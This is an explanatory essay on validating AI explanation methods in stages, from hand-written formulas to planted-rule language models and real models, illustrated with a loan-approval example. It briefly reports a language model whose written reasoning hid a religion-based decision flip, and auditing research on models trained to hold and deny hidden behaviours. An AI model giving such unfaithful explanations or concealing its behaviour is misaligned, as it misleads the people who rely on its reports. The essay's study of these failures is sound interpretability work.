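# Validating explanation methods in stages, from synthetic targets to tasks without ground truth

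## What explanation methods are tested against, and why real models supply no answer key

An explanation method takes an AI model, or part of one, and returns an account of why it behaves as it does. The need for such methods grew with neural networks. A person can read a short decision tree from top to bottom, but a large network consists of millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network turned down a loan. An explanation can be wrong, and a bank or court that acts on a wrong one may be worse off than with none. The field has no agreed way to check explanations. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, and 44.1% reported that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty in their work.

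One response is to validate the method in stages on different targets, meaning the functions, networks or network components it has to explain. The tester starts with targets whose workings the tester wrote, then moves to trained networks and language models in which somebody has planted a known rule, and finishes with real models, for which nobody knows the correct explanation.

### Kinds of explanation

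Suppose a bank uses a model to decide loan applications. The model takes in income, existing debts, postcode and years in the current job, and returns "approve" or "reject". It rejects an applicant, and the bank wants to know why.

The most familiar kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its influence on the output, such as −0.6 for the postcode, −0.3 for the debts and +0.1 for the steady job. A common way to obtain the scores is to alter one part of the input and record how much the output changes (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*). If f(x) is the model's output for application x, and x∖S is the same application with part S altered, the score of S is f(x) − f(x∖S). Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, extend this by generating many altered copies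 of the application and fitting a simple linear model to the results.

Some other methods look inside the network for a circuit, the subset of its components and connections that carries out a given task. In the loan model, the circuit might be a few neurons that compare debts with income and pass the result to the output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe the usual check, which is to run the circuit alone and measure its circuit error, the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full model's.

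Activations are the numbers that a network computes between input and output. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few learned directions, hoping that each direction corresponds to one concept. One direction might become active whenever an application mentions self-employment. It comes without a label, so a person or a language model has to look at the inputs that activate it and write a description, such as "irregular income". Other tools produce descriptions directly. One that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried in *AuditBench* is the activation oracle, a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in ordinary sentences.

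The longest kind of explanation is the report of an auditing agent, a language model that investigates another language model. In Sheshadri and colleagues' set-up, the agent chats with the target, uses whatever tools the experimenters allow and, after writing 25,000 tokens (word pieces), submits ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour. If the bank's model were a language model, one guess might be that it favours applicants who flatter the bank. This guess is about the model's general behaviour, whereas a feature attribution is about one rejected applicant, so a test suited to one will rarely suit the other.

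### Data ground truth and model ground truth

Ground truth is the correct explanation of a target, known independently of the method under test. Researchers use the term for two things, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish. Data ground truth is the set of features that determine the label in the process that generated the data. Model ground truth is the set of features or internal steps that determine the model's output.

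A model can learn a different rule from the one that generated its training data. Suppose a tester simulates loan records under a single rule, that borrowers default if their income is too low. Many applicants in the records round their income or leave it blank, but their postcode is always recorded and closely tracks income. A model trained on these records may come to rely on the postcode and ignore income. An explanation that ranks the postcode first would then describe the model correctly, even though it doesn't match the simulated rule. A tester who marks explanations against that rule would fail the method that produced it and pass one that reported income. The difference also matters legally. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose system learns to predict default from a postcode that also correlates with racial origin,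 so that a seemingly neutral criterion harms one group.

A single method can fall on either side of this distinction, depending on how it is calculated. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines Shapley values, an idea from game theory that SHAP applies to models. Features are revealed one at a time, and a feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The result depends on how the unrevealed features are filled in. The "observational" version uses values that usually accompany the revealed ones, so that a low income suggests a poor postcode. The "interventional" version fills them in without regard to the revealed values.

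Suppose, for example, that the model's score equals a postcode's wealth index and ignores income. Both quantities are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and an applicant stands at −1 on both. The interventional version gives the postcode −1 and income 0, which matches how the model works. In the observational version, learning the income first moves the expected score by −0.8, while learning it after the postcode adds nothing. Income therefore receives the average, −0.4, even though the model ignores it, and the postcode receives the remaining −0.6.

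Chen and colleagues tested both versions on two problems and argue that neither is a mistake. They first trained a model on records from a peer-to-peer lending site to predict default, and let hypothetical applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average. Applicants who followed the interventional ranking lowered their predicted risk far more, because changing a feature that the model ignores does not affect its prediction. The second problem used gene measurements from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. A rejected applicant needs to know how the bank's model works, while a biologist wants to understand the disease and has little interest in the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) works from data and predictions without access to the model, so its explanations can be true only to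 the data.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urged researchers to evaluate the two separately and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it.

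For example, in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote out their reasoning before approving or rejecting loan applications. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It explained the rejection by calling the debt-to-income ratio too high, but in the approval it wrote that the applicant's other strengths outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer could accept either explanation, and neither mentions religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, it cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of responses.

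Human annotations cannot show whether an explanation reflects how a model reached its decision. Suppose a bank asks its loan officers to mark the fields that matter in each application, then scores a method by its overlap with their marks. If the officers mark income and debts, a method that always returned "income and debts" without consulting the model would get a perfect score. Image tests that compare a heat map with a hand-drawn box around the object have the same flaw. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the overlap can be perfect while the model relies on something outside the box. Jacovi and Goldberg explain that people who could say how the model reached its decision would not need an explanation method, so annotators instead supply their view of how it should decide. That view is least useful when the model errs, which is when the bank most needs an explanation.

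An odd-looking explanation is just as hard to judge, because the method may have failed or may have accurately described a model that does something odd. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluation, that a human viewer cannot confidently tell which. Even so, the most common check in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues was comparison with expert knowledge, which 44.1% of respondents used. Another 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

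### Why nobody has the correct explanation of a real model

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but almost never the mechanism that comes out of it. The author of an ordinary program can state what each part is for, but a trained network has no author who can do this. Its owner has every weight and can run it as often as needed, but the weights record the calculation as several billion multiplications, too many for a person to understand without simplifying them, which is the job of the methods being tested. An answer key for a real model would therefore have to come from some explanation method, which would itself need checking.

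Experiments on the inputs help only partly. To find out what income contributes, the bank has to remove it from the application, which in practice means replacing it with another value. A zero produces an applicant with no earnings and a large mortgage, perhaps unlike anyone in the training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe this as a main obstacle to ground truth on natural data, because the replacement can introduce artefacts that affect the output. Explanation methods handle removed inputs differently and often disagree. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, applied four methods to one neural network's prediction of diabetes for one patient. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while integrated gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes, and there is no answer key to show which is right.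 Fixing one correct explanation per patient would not help, because it would stay the same if the hospital replaced the model with one that worked differently.

A model's behaviour may also have more than one correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR (true if exactly one of two inputs is true). It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly and, for each circuit, an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. In a larger set of small networks, none had only one circuit interpretation. The number of interpretations fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, up to about four, so large networks trained on many tasks may have fewer, though nobody has shown this. The paper also considers the view that multiple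 explanations are harmless if each predicts the model's behaviour. They still complicate testing, because an answer key with only one entry would count a valid alternative as wrong.

A mortgage experiment in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) shows why the missing answer key matters. The researchers gave an open language model 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. Approval rates did not differ, but the activations for the two groups moved further apart from layer to layer, and in some layers the researchers could reverse decisions by adding that difference back in. They could not trace the signal to particular features with SAEs, and they concluded that it is spread over many directions. That may well be so, but the result would be the same if the SAE had missed the right feature.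 Telling the two explanations apart would require a model in which the signal's location was already known.

### From human involvement to control over the target

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the best-known classification of tests, which grades them by human involvement. In an application-grounded test, experts use the explanations in their real work. Lawyers, for example, might use them to look for discrimination in refused loans. A human-grounded test simplifies the task, so lay participants see an application with its explanation and try to predict the model's decision. A functionally grounded test needs no participants and instead uses a formal proxy for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree. Ideally, earlier experiments with people have justified this proxy.

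This scheme leaves open whether the tester knows the correct explanation. Both an experiment with loan officers and an automatic score can use either a formula that the tester wrote or the bank's own model. People's performance is also a poor guide to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasons. Staged validation therefore grades tests by how much of the target's mechanism the experimenter controls.

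*ShapBPT* (2026) tested image attributions on two targets. The first was a trained network, which might recognise an object by a detail or by its surroundings. The second was a formula that returns the share of the object's pixels still visible. The formula made the answer key exact but the test less realistic, and one family of methods had to be left out because it needs a neural network. A tester can instead keep the network and control its training data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds and assumes, reasonably, that a network trained to name the shapes relies on them. With language models, the tester can plant a behaviour, creating what researchers call a model organism. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with 14 behaviours across 56 models. Each step brings the target closer to the models people use but makes the correct explanation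 less certain. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, cautions that findings on toy models may not apply to large networks.

| Stage | Loan example | What the tester knows | What the tester gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written target | A formula that approves anyone whose income is three times the yearly repayment | The whole mechanism, and with it the exact model ground truth | Realism, since no training shaped the target. Some methods cannot run on a bare formula |
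| Network trained under control | A small network trained on simulated loans | The rule behind the data and, if training enforced a circuit, the intended internal steps | Certainty that the network follows only the intended route |
| Language model with a planted rule | A language model trained to favour one region and to deny it | The planted behaviour, and how often the model shows it | The internal mechanism, and assurance that a planted behaviour resembles one that arose unplanned |
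| Real model without an answer | The bank's own model | Inputs and outputs and, with full access, weights and activations | The answer key. Only indirect tests remain |

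## The argument from known cases to unknown ones

After the first three stages, a tester knows how well a method explains formulas, small trained networks and language models with planted rules. The bank wants to know whether to believe the method's explanation of its own model. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with three premises:

1. The method recovered the correct explanation of the known targets.
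2. The known targets share with the bank's model whatever made the method succeed.
3. The bank's model presents no obstacle that the known targets lacked.

If all of them hold, the method's explanations of the bank's model deserve trust. Scientists in other fields reason the same way when they calibrate an instrument or test a chemical on rats, and philosophers have studied how such reasoning goes wrong.

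### Whether the method found the answer unaided

A high score on known targets can make a method look more successful than it was. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording treated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, as if it were a brain. Engineers understand the chip completely, and a simulation reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors as it starts up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They applied standard methods for analysing brain recordings, including one that compresses the activity of all the transistors into a few underlying signals. Some of these signals closely tracked the chip's clock and the switch between reading and writing memory.

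To get this apparent success, the researchers set the number of signals to six by hand, because six gave the most interpretable results, and recognised the clock by comparing each signal with 25 that they already knew. Nobody has a list of known signals like this for a brain or a bank's model. Passing the test therefore counts only if the same procedure, including every choice a person makes, will later be used on the real target.

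A method can also reach the right answer with little help from the part being tested. Suppose an auditing agent has a tool for reading activations and correctly reports that a loan model favours one region. If the agent could have learned this by sending the model fifty applications and comparing the decisions, its success is weak evidence for the tool. The relevant comparison is with the black-box baseline, the result the agent reaches using only the model's inputs and outputs.

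### The extrapolator's circle

The obvious reason to expect a method that finds planted rules to also find a rule that the bank's model picked up by itself is that the two targets are alike in the relevant respects. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in his book *Across the Boundaries*, called the problem with this kind of reasoning the extrapolator's circle. Trott explains the problem in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review that relates the book to research on language models. Scientists study a stand-in because they cannot learn enough from the real thing. To justify the stand-in, they have to show that it works like the real thing in the relevant respects, but if they already knew how the real thing works in those respects, they would not need the stand-in.

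In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi (2019) uses examples from education to distinguish three levels at which two populations can differ. Smaller classes may help more where teachers are better, so a district with weaker teachers would gain less. Statisticians can adjust for this if they know how good the teachers are in both places. The adjustment fails if teacher quality matters more in one district than in the other, or if the causal structure differs. For instance, extra lessons might help pupils in one district but harm them in another where classmates look down on anyone who needs extra help.

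The same levels apply to explanation methods. If the simulated applicants are richer than the bank's real ones, the tester can simulate poorer ones, but changing the applicants won't help if the bank's model stores its rule in a form that none of the test targets had.

Steel's solution, comparative process tracing, is to compare the two systems only at the stages where a difference would matter. His example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould that cause cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many of them also carried hepatitis B, a major cause of the same cancer, and deliberately exposing people to a suspected poison would have been unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the toxin. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second phase only mice neutralised the toxin very effectively.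 Human cells in the laboratory also showed DNA damage like that in rats. The researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better model without tracing the whole path from toxin to tumour in humans.

Rats and mice would score about the same on any general measure of similarity to humans, but they differed from each other in one metabolic step. Similarly, a test network with more layers or more realistic data is not necessarily a better stand-in for the bank's model. The tester has to ask what the method depends on. A method that blanks out fields depends on the model reacting sensibly to blanks, which the tester can check in both the test network and the bank's model. A sparse autoencoder depends on activations being sums of a few directions. The tester can partly check this by measuring how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs each model's activations, but it can reconstruct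 them well using directions that match no concept.

Khosrowi doubts that Steel's strategy helps predict the effects of untried policies, because the informative later stages have not happened yet. The strategy works better when the effect has already occurred and the question is what caused it, as when a bank explains a rejection. The bank can also rerun its model with any change to the inputs or activations, whereas toxicologists cannot experiment so freely on people. This reduces the circularity but does not remove it. The tester can rule out particular differences between the bank's model and the test targets, but showing that they work alike in every relevant way would require the explanation that the bank is looking for.

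### Calibration with known signals

Physicists often calibrate an instrument that has produced a new kind of result by feeding it a known signal. Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of science, defends calibration as a good reason to believe a result. In *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, Franklin (2010) describes a dispute over calibration. Joseph Weber reported in the late 1960s that large aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves, about 1,000 times as often as calculations from general relativity predicted. Six other experiments found none. Weber's critics injected acoustic pulses of known energy into their own detectors and found them in the output. Weber's preferred analysis could not find such pulses, whether he or his critics applied it.

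Weber replied, in effect, that the critics had injected the wrong kind of pulse. He conceded that their algorithm was better at detecting short pulses, but he concluded that real gravitational waves arrived as longer pulses, which suited his own algorithm.

The sociologist Harry Collins concluded from disputes of this kind that scientists judge an instrument good because it gives good results, and judge the results good because they come from a good instrument (summarised in Perovic, 2017, *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*). He argued that calibration alone cannot break this circle, and that breaking it requires agreement from outside the experiment. Franklin replies that calibration lets physicists validate a result independently of how they interpret it.

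In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin and Slobodan Perovic add that the gravitational-wave dispute was unusual. In most experiments the test signal is clearly a fair substitute for the real one, and where this is unclear, physicists work hard to show that it is. They also discuss a laser that took a researcher many attempts to build. Everyone agreed that it finally worked, because it could vaporise concrete.

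Explanation methods are closer to Weber's case than to the laser, because there is no agreed sign, like vaporised concrete, that an explanation of the bank's model is right. A pulse injected into a metal bar makes it vibrate, as a gravitational wave would, but a rule that a tester writes into a formula or trains into a network may take quite a different form from one that a model learned by itself.

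### When the test target is unnatural

The modern counterpart of Weber's defence is that a method can fail on a synthetic target because the target is unnatural, yet work well on real models. Suppose the target is a hand-written rule that approves anyone whose income is at least three times the yearly repayment. Its output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is constant everywhere else. A method that scores features by the gradient (the slope of the output) would give income a score of zero for almost every applicant, and so fail the test. The same method might do well on a trained network, which usually returns a probability that rises gradually with income.

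The objection is reasonable, but without limits it would excuse any failure. Three kinds of evidence would answer it or bear it out.

- **A repeat without the suspect property.** The tester can replace the jump with a smooth curve, keep the rule and run the method again. If the method still fails, the jump was not the problem. If it now succeeds, the question becomes whether real models contain such jumps.
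- **A prediction made in advance.** Defenders of a method who say before the test which targets will defeat it, and why, take a risk that somebody who explains away a failure afterwards does not.
- **Evidence from real models that does not rely on the method.** Weber inferred that the pulses were long from detections made with his own algorithm, and those detections were what the critics disputed.

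In Weber's case, the physicist Ronald Drever supplied evidence that did not depend on the disputed detections. According to Franklin, Drever searched for longer pulses and found none. Drever's group also tested Weber's suggestion that energy stored in the bars might amplify weak waves. They injected pulses too weak to detect and ran the detector for two months, but the pulses never became visible.

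### Failure in an easy case

Arguing from failure looks safer than arguing from success. A method that fails on an easy target will presumably fail on a hard one, so researchers can skip the later stages after an early failure. Jonas and Kording apply this reasoning to neuroscience, arguing that if its methods fail on a simple processor, there is little reason to expect them to succeed on a brain. The processor should be much easier because it has one type of transistor, it behaves identically on every run, and researchers can experiment on any part of it.

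The standard methods nevertheless misled them. They forced one transistor after another permanently on and checked whether each game still started. For 186 transistors, exactly one of the three games failed. These transistors carry out basic operations such as addition, which the games happen to use differently, but a similar result in an animal might tempt researchers to infer a region dedicated to one behavior. A few transistors also appeared to respond to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the five that the paper displays have no direct connection with brightness. A third method, which infers influence from whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (both store numbers for the processor), but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

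What the chip results imply for brains depends on whether the chip is easier to analyse in the ways that matter to each method. Jonas and Kording are sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. The chip is small but fragile, and disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Brains often compensate for damage, so switching off parts of them may have different effects. Each game also used many functions at once, and the researchers think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

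The argument is strongest when the hard case contains the easy one. If the bank's model uses income in a simple way among its other calculations, a method that cannot find simple uses of income in a formula will probably miss this use too. The slope method and its jump are an example of the opposite, because the "easy" target contains a difficulty that the real one may lack.

A second lesson from the chip holds whichever system is harder. Many of the results, including rhythms in local activity and weak correlations between pairs of transistors, looked much like results from real brains, but the researchers knew that these results revealed little about how the chip computes. Similar results from a brain therefore cannot by themselves show that anyone has understood it.

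### How much a pass should change the tester's mind

A tester can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a series of passes should raise confidence in a method, provided the tester can say how likely each result would be under each hypothesis. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the tester starts with four hypotheses about the method and gives each a probability of 0.25.

| Hypothesis | Chance of passing a hand-written test | Chance of passing a planted-rule test | Chance of passing a test on natural structure | Probability after two hand-written passes and one planted pass | Probability after a natural pass as well |
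|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generally faithful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Works on anything planted, but not on naturally learned structure | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Works only on simple targets | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

The tester multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how likely the observed result would be if that hypothesis were true, then divides by the total so that the four probabilities again add up to 1. After the method passes one hand-written test, "generally faithful" stands at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) = 0.31. A second pass raises it only to 0.33, because the hypothesis that the method is poor already has little probability left and the other three predict the same result. The planted test lowers the probability of "works only on simple targets" and raises "generally faithful" to 0.45.

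More tests on planted structure cannot raise the probability that the method is generally faithful above 0.5. A generally faithful method and one that is reliable only on planted structure pass such tests equally often, so the results leave the two possibilities equally likely. Distinguishing them requires a test that they pass at different rates, such as one on natural structure. A pass on that test raises the probability of general faithfulness to 0.72, and a failure would lower it to 0.10.

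With the same numbers, an early failure is more informative than a pass. One pass on a hand-written test raises the probability of "generally faithful" from 0.25 to 0.31, while one failure lowers it to 0.09 and puts "poor" at 0.73. These figures assume that the list of hypotheses is complete, but the list leaves out the possibility behind Weber's defence, that a method works on natural structure but not on artificial targets. A tester who takes that possibility seriously should add it to the list, and an early failure would then count for less.

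Multiplying the chances also assumes that the results are independent given a hypothesis. For example, if the method is generally faithful, passing one test makes it no more likely to pass the next. Two formulas that differ only in their coefficients will almost certainly give the same result, so testing the second adds almost no evidence. The assumption matters most for the resource-intensive tests at the end. A second, independent pass on natural structure would raise the probability that the method is generally faithful from 0.72 to 0.89, but a pass that repeats the first in another form should leave it at 0.72.

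The 0.3 is the least certain number in the table. Any test on natural structure has to be indirect, so a method that works only on planted rules might pass more often than the tester thinks. If its real chance of passing were 0.7, a pass would raise the probability of "generally faithful" to only 0.55.

### A proven limit on feature attributions

The premise that the real model holds no new obstacle is the hardest to check, since an obstacle may be one that nobody has thought of. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for one family of methods, an obstacle appears as soon as models become moderately complex. These methods are complete and linear, properties that their users often regard as strengths. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output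 for a reference group. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

In a small example of the problem, two loan models use only income, and the reference applicant earns 20,000. In the first model, the approval score rises steadily from 0.2 at 20,000 to 0.6 at 40,000 and keeps rising. In the second, it climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 at 30,000, then falls to 0.6 at 40,000 and keeps falling. For an applicant who earns 40,000, any complete method gives income a score of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 under either model. Yet a small rise in income would raise this applicant's approval score under the first model and lower it under the second. Adding features that neither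 model uses makes no difference, because linearity keeps the income score the same.

The theorem generalises this. A user sees the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to small changes in a feature, for example "rises" and "falls". Sensitivity and specificity are the user's chances of being right in the two cases. For complete and linear methods, the theorem states that

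specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit. The result rests on four assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value.
- The reference group includes values outside the small range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
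- The user relies on the attribution alone, and the guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including the worst.

The last assumption leaves open the possibility that trained networks rarely resemble the worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. This gave them the correct answers to two narrow questions: whether raising the feature helps more than lowering it, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

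The theorem does not cover every question. In the lending experiment by Chen and colleagues, applicants who followed the interventional Shapley ranking lowered their predicted risk, but they did so by resetting whole features to the average. That is a large move towards the reference group, and complete scores are built around the difference from that group. For very small changes, the slope gives the correct answer.

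For larger ones, the bank can query the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output cannot change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 queries are enough to check whether any of ten features matters, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects found. In their example, a feature change of 5% has an effect if it changes the output by more than 1%.

Linear models also avoid the difficulty that the theorem predicts for networks, because most attribution methods describe them correctly. A tester who uses only weighted sums as hand-written targets will therefore see SHAP pass every time and learn nothing about that difficulty. A curved target, like the second loan model, would reveal it at the first stage.

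*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit for strongly correlated features. Suppose income and postcode carry nearly the same information, and two equally accurate models rely on different ones. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and postcode first for the other, but a stable ranking must stay the same when the bank retrains its model. A ranking can do both only by leaving the two features unordered, which makes it incomplete. ("Complete" here means ordering every pair, whereas in Bilodeau and colleagues it refers to a sum.) The computer-checked proof assumes only that such rival models exist. A tester who treats stability across retraining as a sign of quality may therefore penalise a method for being faithful.

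### More than one mechanism for the same network

Methods that look for circuits face a different problem, which is that a network can have several valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues showed this in small networks by counting the explanations exhaustively, not by proving a theorem. In one approach, they found circuits and then interpreted them. In the other, they started with a candidate algorithm, such as a particular combination of logic gates, and searched the network for places that could hold its intermediate steps. To check a place, they replaced its activations with those from another input and compared the new output with the algorithm's prediction.

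Two candidate algorithms matched a small XOR network perfectly in a total of 159 ways, with at least one match for each algorithm. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of valid explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 when the search started with candidate algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 when it started with circuits. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

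Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but name different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. They assume that explanations consist of logic gates and that any explanation that passes the standard checks is valid, so their count shows that these checks are too weak to pick out one explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one either.

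*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with just two components. If neurons A and B in the loan model both become active when income is high enough, and the model approves when either is active, then A alone reproduces every decision, and so does B alone. These two circuits are equally small, so a preference for small circuits cannot decide between them. A tester can resolve the ambiguity by intervening on single neurons. With A switched off, the full model still approves applicants through B, but the circuit containing only A rejects everyone. Only the circuit with both neurons responds to every such intervention as the full model does. Stricter tests can therefore restore a single answer, at least in this example.

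Controlling the training data does not determine which circuit a network learns, so a tester who knows the rule behind the data still doesn't know which circuit an explanation method should find. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 networks trained to report whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 always answered correctly. As measured by swapping activations between inputs, the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

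The problem also occurs in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found several valid circuits for the same task in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from the open Pythia family. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero also gave completely different results for the same neurons than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

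Having several circuits matters less if they all predict the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* takes a similar view, treating its different circuits as versions of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied defensible analytic choices and obtained different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Two auditors who made different but reasonable choices could therefore get different predictions of how the model would respond to the same change.

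## Targets whose mechanism is written by hand

At the first stage, the tester writes the target as a formula or a short program, or sets the weights of a network one by one. If two auditors then get different circuits from the same model, the tester can tell them which one is there, having built the mechanism.

### Functions for language models to describe

Researchers can use a language model agent to label thousands of neurons. The agent tries inputs, looks at the outputs and writes a description. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) is a benchmark for such agents, with more than 2,000 functions that stand in for neurons and other network components. An agent can run each function on any input but cannot see its code.

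A thousand of the functions are numeric, including straight lines, sine waves and square roots. Another thousand change strings, for example by reversing a word or replacing one letter with another. The remaining 275 deal with the meaning of words. Some return a score for how closely a word relates to a concept, such as road transport, and others return a fact, such as the capital of a country.

Real neurons are rarely this tidy, so the researchers added complications:

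- **Noise.** Some numeric functions add a random amount to every output.
- **Composition.** Most string functions chain simpler operations, and 60 word functions respond to either of two concepts, as many neurons do.
- **Corrupted subdomains.** In one part of its range, the function stops following its rule and returns noise or "undefined".
- **Approximation.** For 15% of the numeric functions, a small trained network imitates the formula.

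The word functions have a less exact answer key than the other functions, because the language model Vicuna computes them from written instructions. Its answers to the factual ones were correct 91.2% of the time, so a tester could occasionally mark an agent wrong because of Vicuna's error.

For numeric functions, the agent submits code. If f is the true function and g is the agent's version, the error is

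E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²],

where E is the average over inputs from −128 to 128. An error below 0.1 counts as success. If f(x) = x, for example, an answer of 0.8x has an error of 0.04 and passes, while 0.6x has an error of 0.16 and fails. Code for a string function has to reproduce the exact output on ten test inputs.

Written descriptions need a different test, in which a second language model reads the description and picks which of three input-output pairs fits it best. One pair comes from the true function and two come from other functions. Each function has ten such questions, and guessing would get a third right. When people answered the same questions about the word functions, their scores closely tracked the model's.

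The best agent, based on GPT-4, wrote successful code for 33% of numeric functions and 23% of string functions. Its written descriptions of the same string functions scored 82%, which suggests that a vague description is often enough to pick the correct pair out of three. Overall, it failed to describe 48% of functions adequately.

Part of the difficulty was finding informative inputs. Agents tended to begin with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders. When the researchers supplied ten starting words, two of them related to the concept, GPT-4's score on concepts rose from 56% to 89%. It also scored 89% when it was given only the outputs for those ten words and could not run its own experiments. On factual functions, however, running its own experiments raised its score from 74% to 92%.

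### A correct description with a missing exception

One FIND function returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. An agent might try Germany, Japan and Kenya, get Berlin, Tokyo and Nairobi, and write "returns the capital of a country". That description is right for about 183 of roughly 195 countries. An agent that picked ten countries at random would still have a 52% chance of never trying a South American one. It would need to try about 42 countries for a 95% chance of seeing the exception, and more to work out which countries it covers.

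The benchmark barely penalises the omission, because only two of the ten questions about this function use South American countries. If the judging model answers the other eight correctly and guesses on these two, the incomplete description scores 8.7 out of 10 on average. The numeric score can penalise such an omission even less. If f(x) = x except between 0 and 10, where it returns roughly 0, an agent that misses the exception has an error of about 0.0002.

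Schwettmann and colleagues found that agents missed the exception in almost every case, although the instructions asked them to look for one. Functions with an exception even scored slightly higher than those without. For a bank, the exception may be what matters most. If its model applied a sensible income rule everywhere except one district, where it rejected everyone, the agent's description would be nearly perfect but leave out the rejections, which a discrimination lawyer would want to know about. This is easy to fix at this stage, because a tester who wrote the exception can score it separately.

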